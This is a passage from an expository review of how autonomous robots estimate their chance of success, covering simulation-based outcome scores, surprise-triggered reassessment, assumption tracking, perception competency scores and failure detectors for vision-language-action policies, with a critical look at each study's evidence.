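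The choice of classes also affects the score. Suppose the hospital wants parcels delivered within ten minutes, and 20 simulated runs take nine minutes while 5 take fourteen. The score is 0.33 with one class per minute, but 0.60 with only two classes, "on time" and "late". With two classes, the formula reduces to 2P − 1, where P is the probability of success, so the operator can recover P from the score.

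For most operators, a plain probability with a few results, such as "80% on time, and the late runs took about fourteen minutes", seems safer to show than a score such as 0.71. People can use calibration methods to check the probability against what happens, but the score doesn't correspond to any observed frequency.

### A simulated aircraft in calm and windy weather

Conlon and colleagues computed these scores for a simulated fixed-wing drone with a learned world model. The drone, with a wingspan of 2.6 meters, had 60 seconds to pass within 25 meters of as many of six targets as it could.

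The world model is a neural network that predicts the drone's next state from its current state and action. Its training data came from 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements in Gazebo, a widely used robotics simulator, with the drone's position, motion, battery level and wind recorded every second. During a mission, the drone's planner tried out many sequences of control movements on this network, carried out the first action of the sequence with the best predicted reward, and started again a second later.

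For each assessment, they ran 25 flights in Gazebo itself and used the learned network only for planning. Simulating the 25 flights on a laptop took an average of 46.7 seconds, and the arithmetic took about half a millisecond. One assessment assumed still air and the other a steady wind of 7.07 m/s. Each covered three outcomes, and the table gives the average with the standard deviation in brackets.

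| Outcome | Calm | Windy | Example of a standard | Score, calm | Score, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) | At least 40% | Above 0.5 | Below −0.5 |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) | Within 20 s | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | At least three | 1.0 | Between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | At least four | −1.0 | Below −0.5 |

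The number of targets visited shows the benefit of looking beyond the average. The drone averaged 3 targets in calm air and 2.5 in wind, but in wind it visited anywhere from none to four, and the score for "at least three" fell from the maximum to roughly zero. The score for "at least four" was slightly higher in wind than in calm air because a few lucky flights reached four targets, but it was still labeled "very bad".

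The drone also reached its first target slightly sooner on average in the wind, perhaps because the wind sometimes pushed it toward the target, but the times varied twice as much. Conlon and colleagues give a score of 1.0 in both conditions for any time limit longer than 20 seconds. On some windy flights, however, the drone reached its first target only near the end of the minute, so the true score in wind must be somewhat lower for most of those limits.

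An operator could use answers like these to decide whether to launch, and researchers have tested similar reports on people. But the experiment is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The formula gives a lower score whenever the simulated results get worse, so the drop in windy weather was close to guaranteed. A stronger test would compare the scores with the results of new flights, preferably by a real aircraft, which Conlon and colleagues leave for future work. Because the training data and the assessment flights came from the same simulator, the experiment could not have revealed an error in the simulator.

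### A hard task or a poor plan?

A score near −1 can mean that the task is too hard for any plan, or that the solver found a bad plan. The doughnut truck scored −1 on the easiest of three maps when its solver had not finished planning. An operator who saw only that score might cancel the delivery when more computing time would have fixed the problem.

Solver quality is meant to tell these cases apart by comparing the robot's solver with a "trusted" one, usually a program that designers can run in advance but that is too slow to use in the field. Each solver's plans produce a range of total rewards in simulation. The score depends on how much the two ranges overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the gap is compared with the rewards seen on other tasks. It runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the robot's solver does as well as the trusted one and lower numbers mean it does worse.

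To avoid running the slow solver before every job, Israelsen and colleagues ran it on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well it would do on a new road network.

Israelsen and colleagues also compared solvers by varying how many moves ahead the truck's solver looked. On a map with 13 junctions, looking six to ten moves ahead was about as good as the trusted setting of nine. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted setting was 25, and only settings of 22 and 28 came close to it. The settings that had worked on the small map did badly on the large one, but looking just one move ahead scored 0.83, better than looking 4 to 19 moves ahead. The researchers suggest that looking a moderate number of moves ahead revealed enough danger to make the truck hesitate, and that it lost points for the delay.

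A score of 1 means only that the robot's solver matches the trusted reference solver. If the reference solver is poor at a certain type of task, the robot can match it and still fail.

### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the estimate inherits the simulator's errors, as QACE's descriptions do. Running a faulty simulation more times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct those errors. The framework of Israelsen and colleagues includes a factor for model quality, but this factor is only partly developed. It is also hardest to compute before a robot's first job in a new place, when the operator needs it most.

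Even with a perfect simulator, 25 runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A failure that happens in 5% of runs has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of never appearing in them. The drone that met its standard in 20 of 25 flights could plausibly have a true success rate from about 60% to 90%. Even a score of 1.0 from 25 flights is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, by the same reasoning as for test runs without a failure.

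Simulating more flights can fix the sampling problem. At the aircraft's rate of about 47 seconds per 25 simulated flights, 100 would take roughly three minutes and would have a less than 1% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 5% of flights. A hospital could often wait that long, but a crew launching a drone in an emergency might not be able to.

An estimate that was correct before the task can also become wrong later, for example if a lift breaks down. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) addresses this by having the robot repeat the assessment during the task when observations no longer match its model's predictions.

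### World models with uncertainty estimates

One response to the objection is to build world models that also estimate how uncertain their forecasts are. Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation that remains however much data the designers collect, such as whether a visitor steps in front of the robot. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example about a type of floor missing from its training data, and more data can reduce it.

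Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, began with aleatoric uncertainty. Their world model receives only the starting state. At each step until the task ends, the robot's controller picks an action and the model draws a possible next state at random, according to its learned probabilities. The model also has a memory of earlier steps, which matters when something hidden, such as a weak motor, affects the whole run, because early movements contain clues about it.

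The model was tested on Pusher, a simulated two-jointed arm that pushes a ball to a target. Using 100 forecasts from one starting position, the system could report, for example, an 83% chance that the ball reaches the target within 15 seconds, or a 4% chance that its speed exceeds 0.8 m/s. An operator can understand these estimates without knowing anything about rewards.

Unlike the aircraft experiment, this one compared forecasts with outcomes. Over 1,000 starting conditions, the model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.088 (lower is better), compared with 0.199 for a model without memory and 0.162 for one that always predicted a single future. Its stated probabilities also came closest to the observed frequencies, but did not match them exactly. The model did not measure uncertainty due to gaps in what it had learned, a limitation that Acharya and colleagues acknowledged, particularly for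 conditions outside the training data.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, addressed this gap with an *ensemble*, a group of world models trained separately for the same job. Where the training data are plentiful, the models tend to agree. Where data are scarce, they have less to hold them together, and their forecasts spread apart. If H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is, and θ stands for the parameters of one model in the group, then

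$$U_{\text{epistemic}}=H\bigl[p(s_{1:T}\mid s_0,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[H\bigl[p(s_{1:T}\mid s_0,a,\theta)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The first term is the spread of all the models' forecasts combined, for the states s₁ to s_T that follow from a starting state s₀ and a series of actions a. The second is the average spread within each model's own forecast, which serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. What is left over is disagreement between the models. They applied this to Pusher in three conditions, measuring entropy in bits:

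| Condition | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random noise in the arm's movements | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The last row shows why a probability of success isn't enough. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the unfamiliar states, yet the forecast there was higher than in the noisy condition. An operator who saw only the percentages would choose the unfamiliar states over the noisy condition, even though the models were least reliable there. The results don't include the actual success rates, so the 84.3% forecast might have been about right, but the high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to test before relying on it.

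Separating the two sources of uncertainty is harder than the formula suggests. If a model is trained to estimate randomness before it has learned enough about the world, its estimate will include some of its own errors, and the same uncertainty gets counted twice. In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) addressed this by first training an ensemble to predict whole runs. They then picked models from the ensemble at random, subtracted their predictions from what happened, and trained another network on the differences. Each forecast is the prediction of one model in the ensemble plus a randomly drawn difference.

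They tested this on Pusher and on a simulated drone with a payload whose weight the model couldn't observe, with plentiful and with scarce training data. Each Brier score comes from 250 scenarios:

| Task and training data | Two-stage model | Earlier model with memory | Model without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, plentiful | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, scarce | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
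| Drone, plentiful | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, scarce | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The two-stage model scored best every time, but most of the competing scores were poor. Predicting a 50% chance of success before every run would score exactly 0.25, and most of the competing scores were worse than that. On the drone with scarce data, the two-stage model scored only slightly better than 0.25. Its results on Pusher were much better, and they stayed good when the researchers cut the training data to a tenth.

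The earlier type of model with memory had a Brier score of 0.088 in its own paper, but it did far worse here, on a version of Pusher that defines success differently. A good Brier score on one task is therefore weak evidence that the model will score well on another, even with the same simulated arm.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and the models' inputs were short lists of numbers such as positions and speeds. A hospital corridor seen through a camera is much harder to predict. The models in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. If both lifts were working during every run in the training data, and the models' description of the building doesn't record whether a lift is out of order, all the models will predict a normal ride to the fourth floor even when one is broken. Because their predictions agree closely, the robot will report a high chance of success with low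 uncertainty. Israelsen and colleagues write that such a system can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for".

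## How can a robot notice during a task that its estimate no longer holds?

The hospital robot reports a 90% chance of reaching the fourth floor on time and sets off. Two minutes later, a cleaner closes the corridor outside the lifts to mop it. The operator's screen still shows 90%, although none of the simulated runs behind that estimate included a closed corridor.

The robot cannot keep its estimate current by repeating the whole assessment every second, because the assessment takes far too long. In one set of experiments with a small wheeled robot, a single reassessment took about 46 seconds. Researchers have therefore looked for quick checks that can run throughout a task and show when the full assessment is worth repeating.

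### Measuring surprise

A robot with a world model can compare what it observes with what the simulated runs predicted for that moment. The probability of the observation is a poor measure by itself, because when there are many possible outcomes, each is unlikely. Even when the delivery is going to plan, the chance of finding the robot at any exact spot in the corridor is tiny.

The *surprise index* compares the observation with the alternatives. Conlon and colleagues define it as the total probability of all events less likely than the one observed:

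$$\mathrm{SI}(e)=\sum_{x:\;p(x)<p(e)}p(x)$$

For a continuous quantity such as position, an integral replaces the sum. The index runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising). Suppose the world model predicts how many people the robot will see when it enters the lobby:

| People in the lobby | Predicted probability | Less likely outcomes | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.02 |
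| 1 | 0.20 | 0, 4, 5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0, 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.02 | None | 0.00 |

An empty lobby is almost as surprising as a packed one. This is useful because the old estimate may be too low as well as too high. However, if the model gave every count the same probability, no count would be less likely than another, so every count would score 0 on the index, even though the forecast ruled none of them out.

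When the prediction is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the index is the chance that a value drawn from the prediction would be at least as far from the average as the observation, in either direction. An observation two standard deviations from the average has an index of about 0.05.

A robot has to monitor several quantities at once. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a follow-up paper from the same group, combines them into a *model quality assessment* (MQA). This is a working version of the model-quality factor in the framework of Israelsen and colleagues. Designers choose a list I of variables that bear on competence, and the score at time t is the lowest surprise index among them:

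$$\mathrm{MQA}_t=\min_{i\in I}\ \mathrm{SI}(s_{t,i})$$

Here s_{t,i} is the observed value of variable i at time t, and the index compares it with the values predicted for that time. If the indices for position, battery level and speed are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.02, the score is 0.02, the lowest of the three. Their average, 0.34, would have hidden the problem with the speed.

Each extra variable also adds a chance of a false alarm. Even with a perfect model, the index for a continuous variable falls below 0.05 in 5% of checks. With three independent variables, the lowest index falls below 0.05 in about 14% of checks (1 − 0.95³). The score can also miss unusual combinations of values that are each common on their own. Motors often run at full power, for example on a ramp, and robots often stand still, but a robot that does both at once probably has a stuck wheel.

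Israelsen and colleagues point out that when the world model is a neural network or a simulator with many variables, testing how well it fits the data remains an open problem. The experiments with the surprise index therefore used short lists of numbers, such as positions and obstacle counts, rather than raw camera images.

### Repeating the simulation only when needed

*Event-triggered outcome assessment* uses the surprise index to decide when to repeat the slow assessment:

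1. Before the task, the robot reports an outcome score from simulated runs and stores the range of states that they predict for each moment.
2. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction and computes the model quality score.
3. If this score is above a threshold δ, the robot carries on and the old estimate stands.
4. If the score falls below δ, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new outcome score.

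The last step works only if the world model now includes whatever caused the surprise. If the robot has stopped at the closed corridor but its map still shows a clear route, the new simulation will produce an estimate as optimistic as the old one.

Conlon and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated vehicle that carried supplies across a 50-by-50 grid to one of three destinations. Craters damaged the vehicle, and dust made its movements less predictable. The vehicle monitored how many craters and dust zones it could see, with a threshold of 0.05, and headed for the destination with the best outcome score. They ran 100 deliveries per condition. When the obstacles did not move, a single assessment at the start did as well as the event-triggered version, and both beat a random choice of destination. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the event-triggered version made significantly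 more deliveries than either alternative. In a separate test, its score fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

The follow-up paper tested a wheeled robot in a 4-by-10-meter space, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. In some runs, the robot's world model included a patch of rough ground on the route. In others, it left out the rough ground or an obstacle blocking the path. Across 20 runs per condition, model quality was significantly lower when the model left out these features. The real robot, which encountered sandbags and a cardboard box, showed the same pattern.

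The researchers then tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1 in simulation. At 0, the robot never repeated its first assessment, and at 1 it did so almost constantly. Higher thresholds reduced the error in the outcome score (correlation −0.75) but increased the share of time spent on assessment (correlation 0.86). On average, the quick check took 0.003 seconds and the full assessment, which used only ten simulated runs, took 46.17 seconds, roughly 15,000 times as long.

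The researchers concluded that a threshold close to zero was a good compromise, and suggested a higher one for a Mars rover than for a food delivery robot, which shouldn't keep stopping. But a low threshold can delay the response. Because they never let the predicted spread of positions fall below 1 meter, a robot with a threshold of 0.1 had to be about 1.6 meters from its expected position along some axis before it reassessed.

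In these results, "error" is the difference between the event-triggered scores and scores from a simulation repeated at every step. The researchers did not compare the scores with how often the robot reached its goal. The experiment shows that occasional reassessment can produce scores close to those from constant reassessment, but a mistake in the simulator would affect both. The robot's 60-second limit covered only its driving time, whereas a hospital robot would have to wait in the corridor during each reassessment or drive on with an outdated estimate. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that reusing earlier simulated runs and adding to them might shorten reassessment, but nobody has yet shown that this works on a real robot in changing surroundings.

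In a final demonstration, one of the researchers acted as the operator for ten runs, with a threshold of 0.05. The robot stopped in front of a box, which triggered a reassessment because the model had predicted that it would keep moving. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the operator steered it around the box, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. In the live tests, printed markers identified the obstacles, and cameras around the room tracked the robot's position. A hospital robot would have to recognize the cleaner's barrier without such markers or cameras.

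### Checking what the software takes for granted

Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from the assumptions that designers make when they write a robot's software. A program that builds a map from camera images may assume that the images are up to date and that their colors are correct. A route planner may assume that only the robot moves, and the steering software may assume that the wheels turn at the expected speed. The designers write a small program, called an *alignment checker*, for each assumption they can test. Because they will miss some assumptions, they also write a few *progress checkers*, which measure things like average speed and the share of the route covered.

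A broken assumption may or may not affect the task, so the robot uses past runs to learn how much difference such violations make. Let t be the time elapsed and C the planner's estimate of the time remaining if everything goes well. The predicted total time is

$$\hat T=t+\eta\,C$$

where η is the factor by which the rest of the task overruns the plan. The robot searches its past runs for the moments when the checkers gave the most similar readings. Each of these moments supplies a value of η, and closer matches get more weight.

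For example, the hospital robot might be four minutes into a delivery with a ten-minute limit. Its camera image is blurred, and its planner estimates five more minutes. At the most similar past moment, the rest of the run took 1.6 times as long as planned, which would give a total of 12 minutes this time. Two weaker matches have factors of 1.1 and 1.0, for totals of 9.5 and 9 minutes. If the three matches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimated chance of arriving on time is 50%, the combined weight of the two that finish within the limit.

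Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, one looking for its charger and one in a grid maze, and on a real arm that had five minutes to arrange nine blocks. For the charger task, they varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift over 41 runs in each of four mazes, using two mazes for learning and two for testing. Runs with more violations per second took longer, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. The arm had 30 learning runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera settings in two-thirds of each set.

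In all three experiments, the estimates distinguished successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. The alignment checkers generally reached that point much earlier than the progress checkers, especially in the charger and block tasks, where the camera captured the whole scene at once.

The researchers also changed the conditions in the middle of some runs:

| Change | Alignment checkers alone | Progress checkers alone |
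|---|---|---|
| The charger robot's camera becomes noisy after 60 seconds | The estimate drops at once | The estimate drops slowly |
| A wheel fault, worse than any in the past runs, makes the charger robot drive in circles | They detect the violation, but the estimate stays high for a long time | The estimate stays high for a long time |
| For 60 seconds, a person moves each block as the arm reaches for it | The estimate stays high | The estimate drops within about 40 seconds |

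In the run with the blocks, the checker meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly, and the past runs contained nothing similar. Each row describes a single run, so these results show what can go wrong but not how often.

Writing the checkers is a lot of work. The charger robot's own software took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took over 2,700. The sensor checkers alone achieved most of the discrimination in that task, so designers may not need all of them. But the method suits software written in separate parts, each with a known purpose. A VLA model is a single trained network, so its developers could at best list what its training data had in common, such as the lighting or camera position.

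### What each method needs and misses

Event-triggered assessment needs a world model that it can update during the task. It doesn't need examples of failure, so the robot could use it on its first day if the hospital has a good simulator. Assumption tracking works without a simulator but needs past runs in which similar things went wrong.

A low model quality score shows that the prediction was wrong, but the task may still be going well. For example, a robot that waits for a stretcher to pass will soon be several meters from its expected position, and may then spend most of a minute on a reassessment that shows it will still arrive on time. Assumption tracking handles this better if the past runs include similar waits, because the robot will have learned that they cause little delay.

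Failures that don't look surprising are more dangerous. Suppose the latch on the parcel tray is loose, the parcel falls out, and the world model has no variable for the parcel. The robot will still reach the ward exactly as predicted, so its model quality score will be high and its progress checkers will show an excellent run. Assumption tracking would catch the failure only if a designer had written a checker for the latch.

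Either method can also fail when the robot misreads its surroundings. If the camera software mistakes a glass door for open corridor, the door won't appear in the world model. A checker that relies on the same software won't detect the door either, so the robot may not notice the error until it collides with the door.

### Detecting images that a perception model handles badly

Camera software often includes a classifier, a network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes such as "clear floor" or "stairs". It assigns each class a probability, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. The probabilities always add up to 1 across these classes, so a classifier never trained on folded wheelchairs could label one "clear floor" with 98% confidence.

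Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, correct for this by also estimating whether the image is familiar. If X is the image and D means that it comes from the same kind of data as the training images, then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid X)\ \ge\ P(\text{correct}\mid X,D)\;P(D\mid X)$$

The classifier's confidence is the first factor on the right. For the second, the researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. They convert its error into a probability that the image is familiar by comparing it with errors on familiar images held back from training, then adjust the result so that the average score on those images matches the classifier's accuracy. With a confidence of 0.98 and a 10% chance that the image is familiar, the wheelchair would score about 0.10.

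PaRCE was compared with 11 other methods on three sets of images. The training images left out astronauts and buildings from the simulated moon scenes, 20 km/h signs from the German speed-limit signs, and the area around the pavilion from the park photographs. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones, and from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong.

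| Images | Unfamiliar: PaRCE | Unfamiliar: classifier's confidence | Familiar but wrong: PaRCE | Familiar but wrong: classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Park | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

PaRCE was the best method, or tied for best, at detecting unfamiliar images, but it was no better than the classifier's own confidence at catching mistakes on familiar ones in any of the three sets. A high PaRCE score is therefore good evidence that an image is familiar, but much weaker evidence that the classifier's label is right.

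A score for the whole image also doesn't show where the unfamiliar object is. To locate it, Pohland and Tomlin hide one region at a time and have another network fill it in. A region that the network fills in badly is probably unfamiliar. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), they tested the benefit on a simulated moon vehicle, with 50 runs for each version of its software. Without any competence score, the vehicle collided with something in 70% of runs and reached its goal in 62%. When it backed up and turned whenever the whole-image score was low, it collided in 4% of runs but ran out of time in 90%. When it used both the whole-image and regional scores and avoided paths through unfamiliar regions, it again collided in 4% of runs but reached its goal every time. Collisions still happened partly because the camera had a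 narrow view and the vehicle didn't remember obstacles that had left that view.

On the park images, the regional scores had an AUROC of only 0.74 for picking out unfamiliar areas, compared with 0.92 for the best competing method. Pohland and Tomlin attribute this to the simple program that divides the image into regions, which works poorly on complex scenes. The scores may therefore be less reliable in a busy hospital than on the moon. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) also stresses that a system must assess its competence quickly enough not to interrupt its decisions. The regional scores took between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds per image, which is fast enough for a slow delivery robot but perhaps not for a car.

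The operator might also want to know why a score is low, since glare and an unknown object call for different responses. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) asked a model that handles both text and images to name the cause. They used 600 moon images and 600 speed-limit sign images with six known causes: an unfamiliar object or sign, brightness, contrast, color saturation, noise and pixelation. The model was right about 19% of the time from the image alone, and about 30% to 37% of the time when it was also given a *counterfactual*, a similar image that the classifier could handle.

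After further training on a few thousand images with explanations, the model, an 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, reached nearly 100% accuracy, and the counterfactuals no longer helped. Newer models may need less training. But the test covered only those six causes, so the operator can't assume the explanation would be right for another one, such as a smear on the lens.

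## How can failure be predicted in robot policies that have no explicit world model?

A VLA model has no separate part that predicts the result of each movement, so an assessor has no simulated runs to count and no forecast to compare with what the robot observes. Engineers could run the model in an external simulator, but for the hospital robot they would have to build a realistic copy of the wards and their visitors. Researchers have instead looked for signs of failure in the probabilities the network assigns to its movements, in its internal signals, and in how well its successive plans agree.

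### How a VLA model chooses a movement

Suppose the hospital robot gets an arm, a VLA model to control it, and the instruction "put the parcel on the second shelf". At each step, the model receives the latest camera images and returns a movement. Some models, including OpenVLA, describe a movement with seven numbers, which cover the hand's position, its rotation and the gripper. They divide the range of each number into bins (256 in MolmoAct, another open model). They then give every bin a probability and pick the most likely one, much as a language model picks the next word.

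Other models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, use *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a plan for the next few moments. The robot carries out the first few movements of the plan, takes new images and plans again. With either design, the output is a list of movements, with no prediction of where the parcel will end up.

### Confidence from action probabilities

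For models that use bins, Zollo and Zemel compute a confidence score by averaging the probabilities of the chosen bins:

$$c_t=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k\,p^{(d)}_{t,k}$$

Here D is the number of dimensions (seven for OpenVLA), and the p term is the probability of bin k for dimension d at time t. If six of the chosen bins have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper's bin has 0.30, the confidence is still 0.86, because averaging obscures the one doubtful choice. Using only the lowest probability doesn't solve the problem, because that score carried no usable information in Godwin's test of OpenVLA.

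Zollo and Zemel predict the outcome of a whole task from the probabilities that the robot's network gives to single movements. They reason that a robot succeeds more often in familiar situations, where the network tends to give one movement a high probability.

The tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. They covered four models on four groups of tasks and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three groups, for a total of 22 combinations with 500 runs each. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the confidence before the first movement tended to have a lower calibration error where the model succeeded more often, partly because the average confidence was closer to the success rate in those cases. The other two models, UniVLA and NORA, showed no clear trend. Their bins don't correspond to single parts of a movement, which may weaken the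 link between probability and success.

The score's calibration also changes during a run. In all six OpenVLA combinations that Zollo and Zemel followed over time, it improved sharply until about halfway through, then leveled off or got worse. UniVLA showed a similar pattern. The early improvement makes sense because the robot collects more information as it approaches the object. The later decline happens because the score measures the probability the network gives to its next movement, which may still be very high after the parcel has fallen behind the shelf and the chance of success is zero.

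Zollo and Zemel calculated the halfway point from the length of each completed run, so an operator could not identify it while the robot was still working. *SAFE* points out that LIBERO stops a run as soon as it succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit. The halfway point therefore comes later in a failed run than in a successful one, and some of the mid-task pattern might come from that difference.

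Two lightweight corrections reduce the calibration error. One has a language model reword the instruction in 20 ways, for example "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and averages the confidence over all of them. The robot still acts on the original wording. Averaging lowered the expected calibration error in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA, and raised it slightly in the sixth.

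The other correction treats each dimension separately. Calibration errors differed by a factor of up to two between dimensions, perhaps because some movements, such as opening the gripper, are much more common in the training data than others. Zollo and Zemel replace each chosen bin's probability p with

$$\tilde p^{(d)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d\,p^{(d)}+\beta_d)}}$$

and choose α and β for each dimension so that the results fit the recorded outcomes of past runs. This cut the calibration error by almost 20% in some cases. It used 100 runs with known outcomes for each model and group of tasks, which a hospital would have to collect for its own tasks.

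Both corrections target calibration, but the main weakness of action probabilities is that they distinguish poorly between failed and successful runs. *SAFE* tested four scores based on them, and in simulation their average AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.62 on tasks not used to tune the detectors. On a real robot, they were between 0.46 and 0.54, which is about chance. Flow-matching models such as π0 don't provide these scores because they produce a plan without a probability.

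### Reading the network's internal signals

As a network turns an image into a movement, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called hidden states. *SAFE* plotted the hidden states from the last layer as points on a two-dimensional map. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that does use bins, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region of the map. In one run, the points entered this region after the robot dropped a pot.

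Their detector is a small network with one or two layers that turns hidden states into a failure score. In the simpler version, the score is

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

where e_τ is the hidden state at step τ, g is the small network, and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the scores of failed runs up and those of successful runs down. It needs only a label for each whole run, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. The detector takes less than a minute to train and adds less than a millisecond to each step. But because its score adds up over time, it is not a probability, and an operator can't use it to decide whether a delivery has a 10% risk of failure.

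The researchers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. Failed LIBERO runs always last until the time limit, so a detector that measured only elapsed time would have separated them perfectly from successful runs. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Failure score | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
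|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities (four versions) | 0.48–0.56 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Distance to hidden states from past runs | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

A task is "new" if the detector had not trained on any runs of it. The robot policies had already trained on LIBERO, so those tests don't show how well the detector works when a task is also new to the robot. The simulated results for action probabilities cover only two of the four tests, because the models in the other two don't use bins. *SAFE* averaged 0.77 on new tasks in those same two tests, so its advantage doesn't come from easier tests.

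On a real robot arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as pressing a button or unfolding a cloth. On new tasks, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one in only about 64 of 100 pairs. The researchers suggest that failures in these more varied tasks had less in common, and their hidden states did not form a clear failure region on the map. A hospital could therefore expect a detector trained on its own deliveries to work better than one trained elsewhere.

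Training a failure detector on the robot's own deliveries would require failed runs, and nobody should cause 30 failures per task around patients. Huang and colleagues' VLAConf method avoids this by learning only from successful demonstrations, and it separated successes from failures well in simulation. Both methods need access to the network's hidden states, so a hospital that bought the robot as a closed product would depend on the manufacturer for the detector.

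### Unfamiliar scenes and inconsistent plans

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also predicts failures without using data from failed runs. It combines a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is with a measure of how uncertain the robot's plan is.

One way to measure unfamiliarity is to train a network on scenes from successful runs to copy the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate on scenes unlike those in training, so the difference between the two outputs serves as a novelty score.

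The policy generates between 30 and 256 versions of its plan from the same images, and the researchers compute the entropy of the positions in them. Variance would be misleading because, if the robot can pass a trolley on the left or the right, its plans may form two tight groups far apart. The variance is then high even though each plan clearly goes to one side. The entropy stays low because the plans fall into only two places.

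The method adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and sounds an alarm only when both totals are too high. This is meant to avoid alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the robot can handle. The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm was 78%, compared with 69% for the best existing method. When the method caught a failure, the alarm sounded after an average of 30% of the maximum run time. But each policy in these tests had learned only one task, so the results may not carry over to VLA models.

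Generating many plans is also slow for a large network. According to *SAFE*, producing ten plans instead of one takes π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST more than twice as long. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that needs only one plan at a time. Suppose the robot plans ten movements, carries out five and plans again. The last five movements of the old plan and the first five of the new one cover the same moments, so a program can compare them. A large disagreement suggests that the robot is behaving erratically. The method divides the disagreement by how much the robot is moving, since a two-centimeter difference matters more when the robot is placing a vial than when it is swinging its arm across a table. It also smooths the result over time, because a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once.

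They combine this with a novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance between the current hidden state f and those from the training data:

$$d^2=(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average hidden state, and Σ describes how much the signals normally vary, individually and together. A deviation counts for more in a signal that usually stays almost constant. Computing the two scores adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, and either one triggers an alarm if it is too high.

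Seligmann and colleagues tested this on two VLA models, X-VLA and π0.5 (a successor to π0), using six real tasks and a large simulated benchmark. Comparing plans worked well when a failing robot moved jerkily, while the novelty score worked better when the robot kept repeating the same failed attempt. Both can miss a failure that looks smooth and familiar, such as stopping too early or ignoring part of the instruction. If the hospital robot neatly puts the parcel on the wrong shelf, both scores may stay low. For such cases, they suggest adding a model that can judge from images whether the task is going as instructed.

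### Setting the alarm threshold

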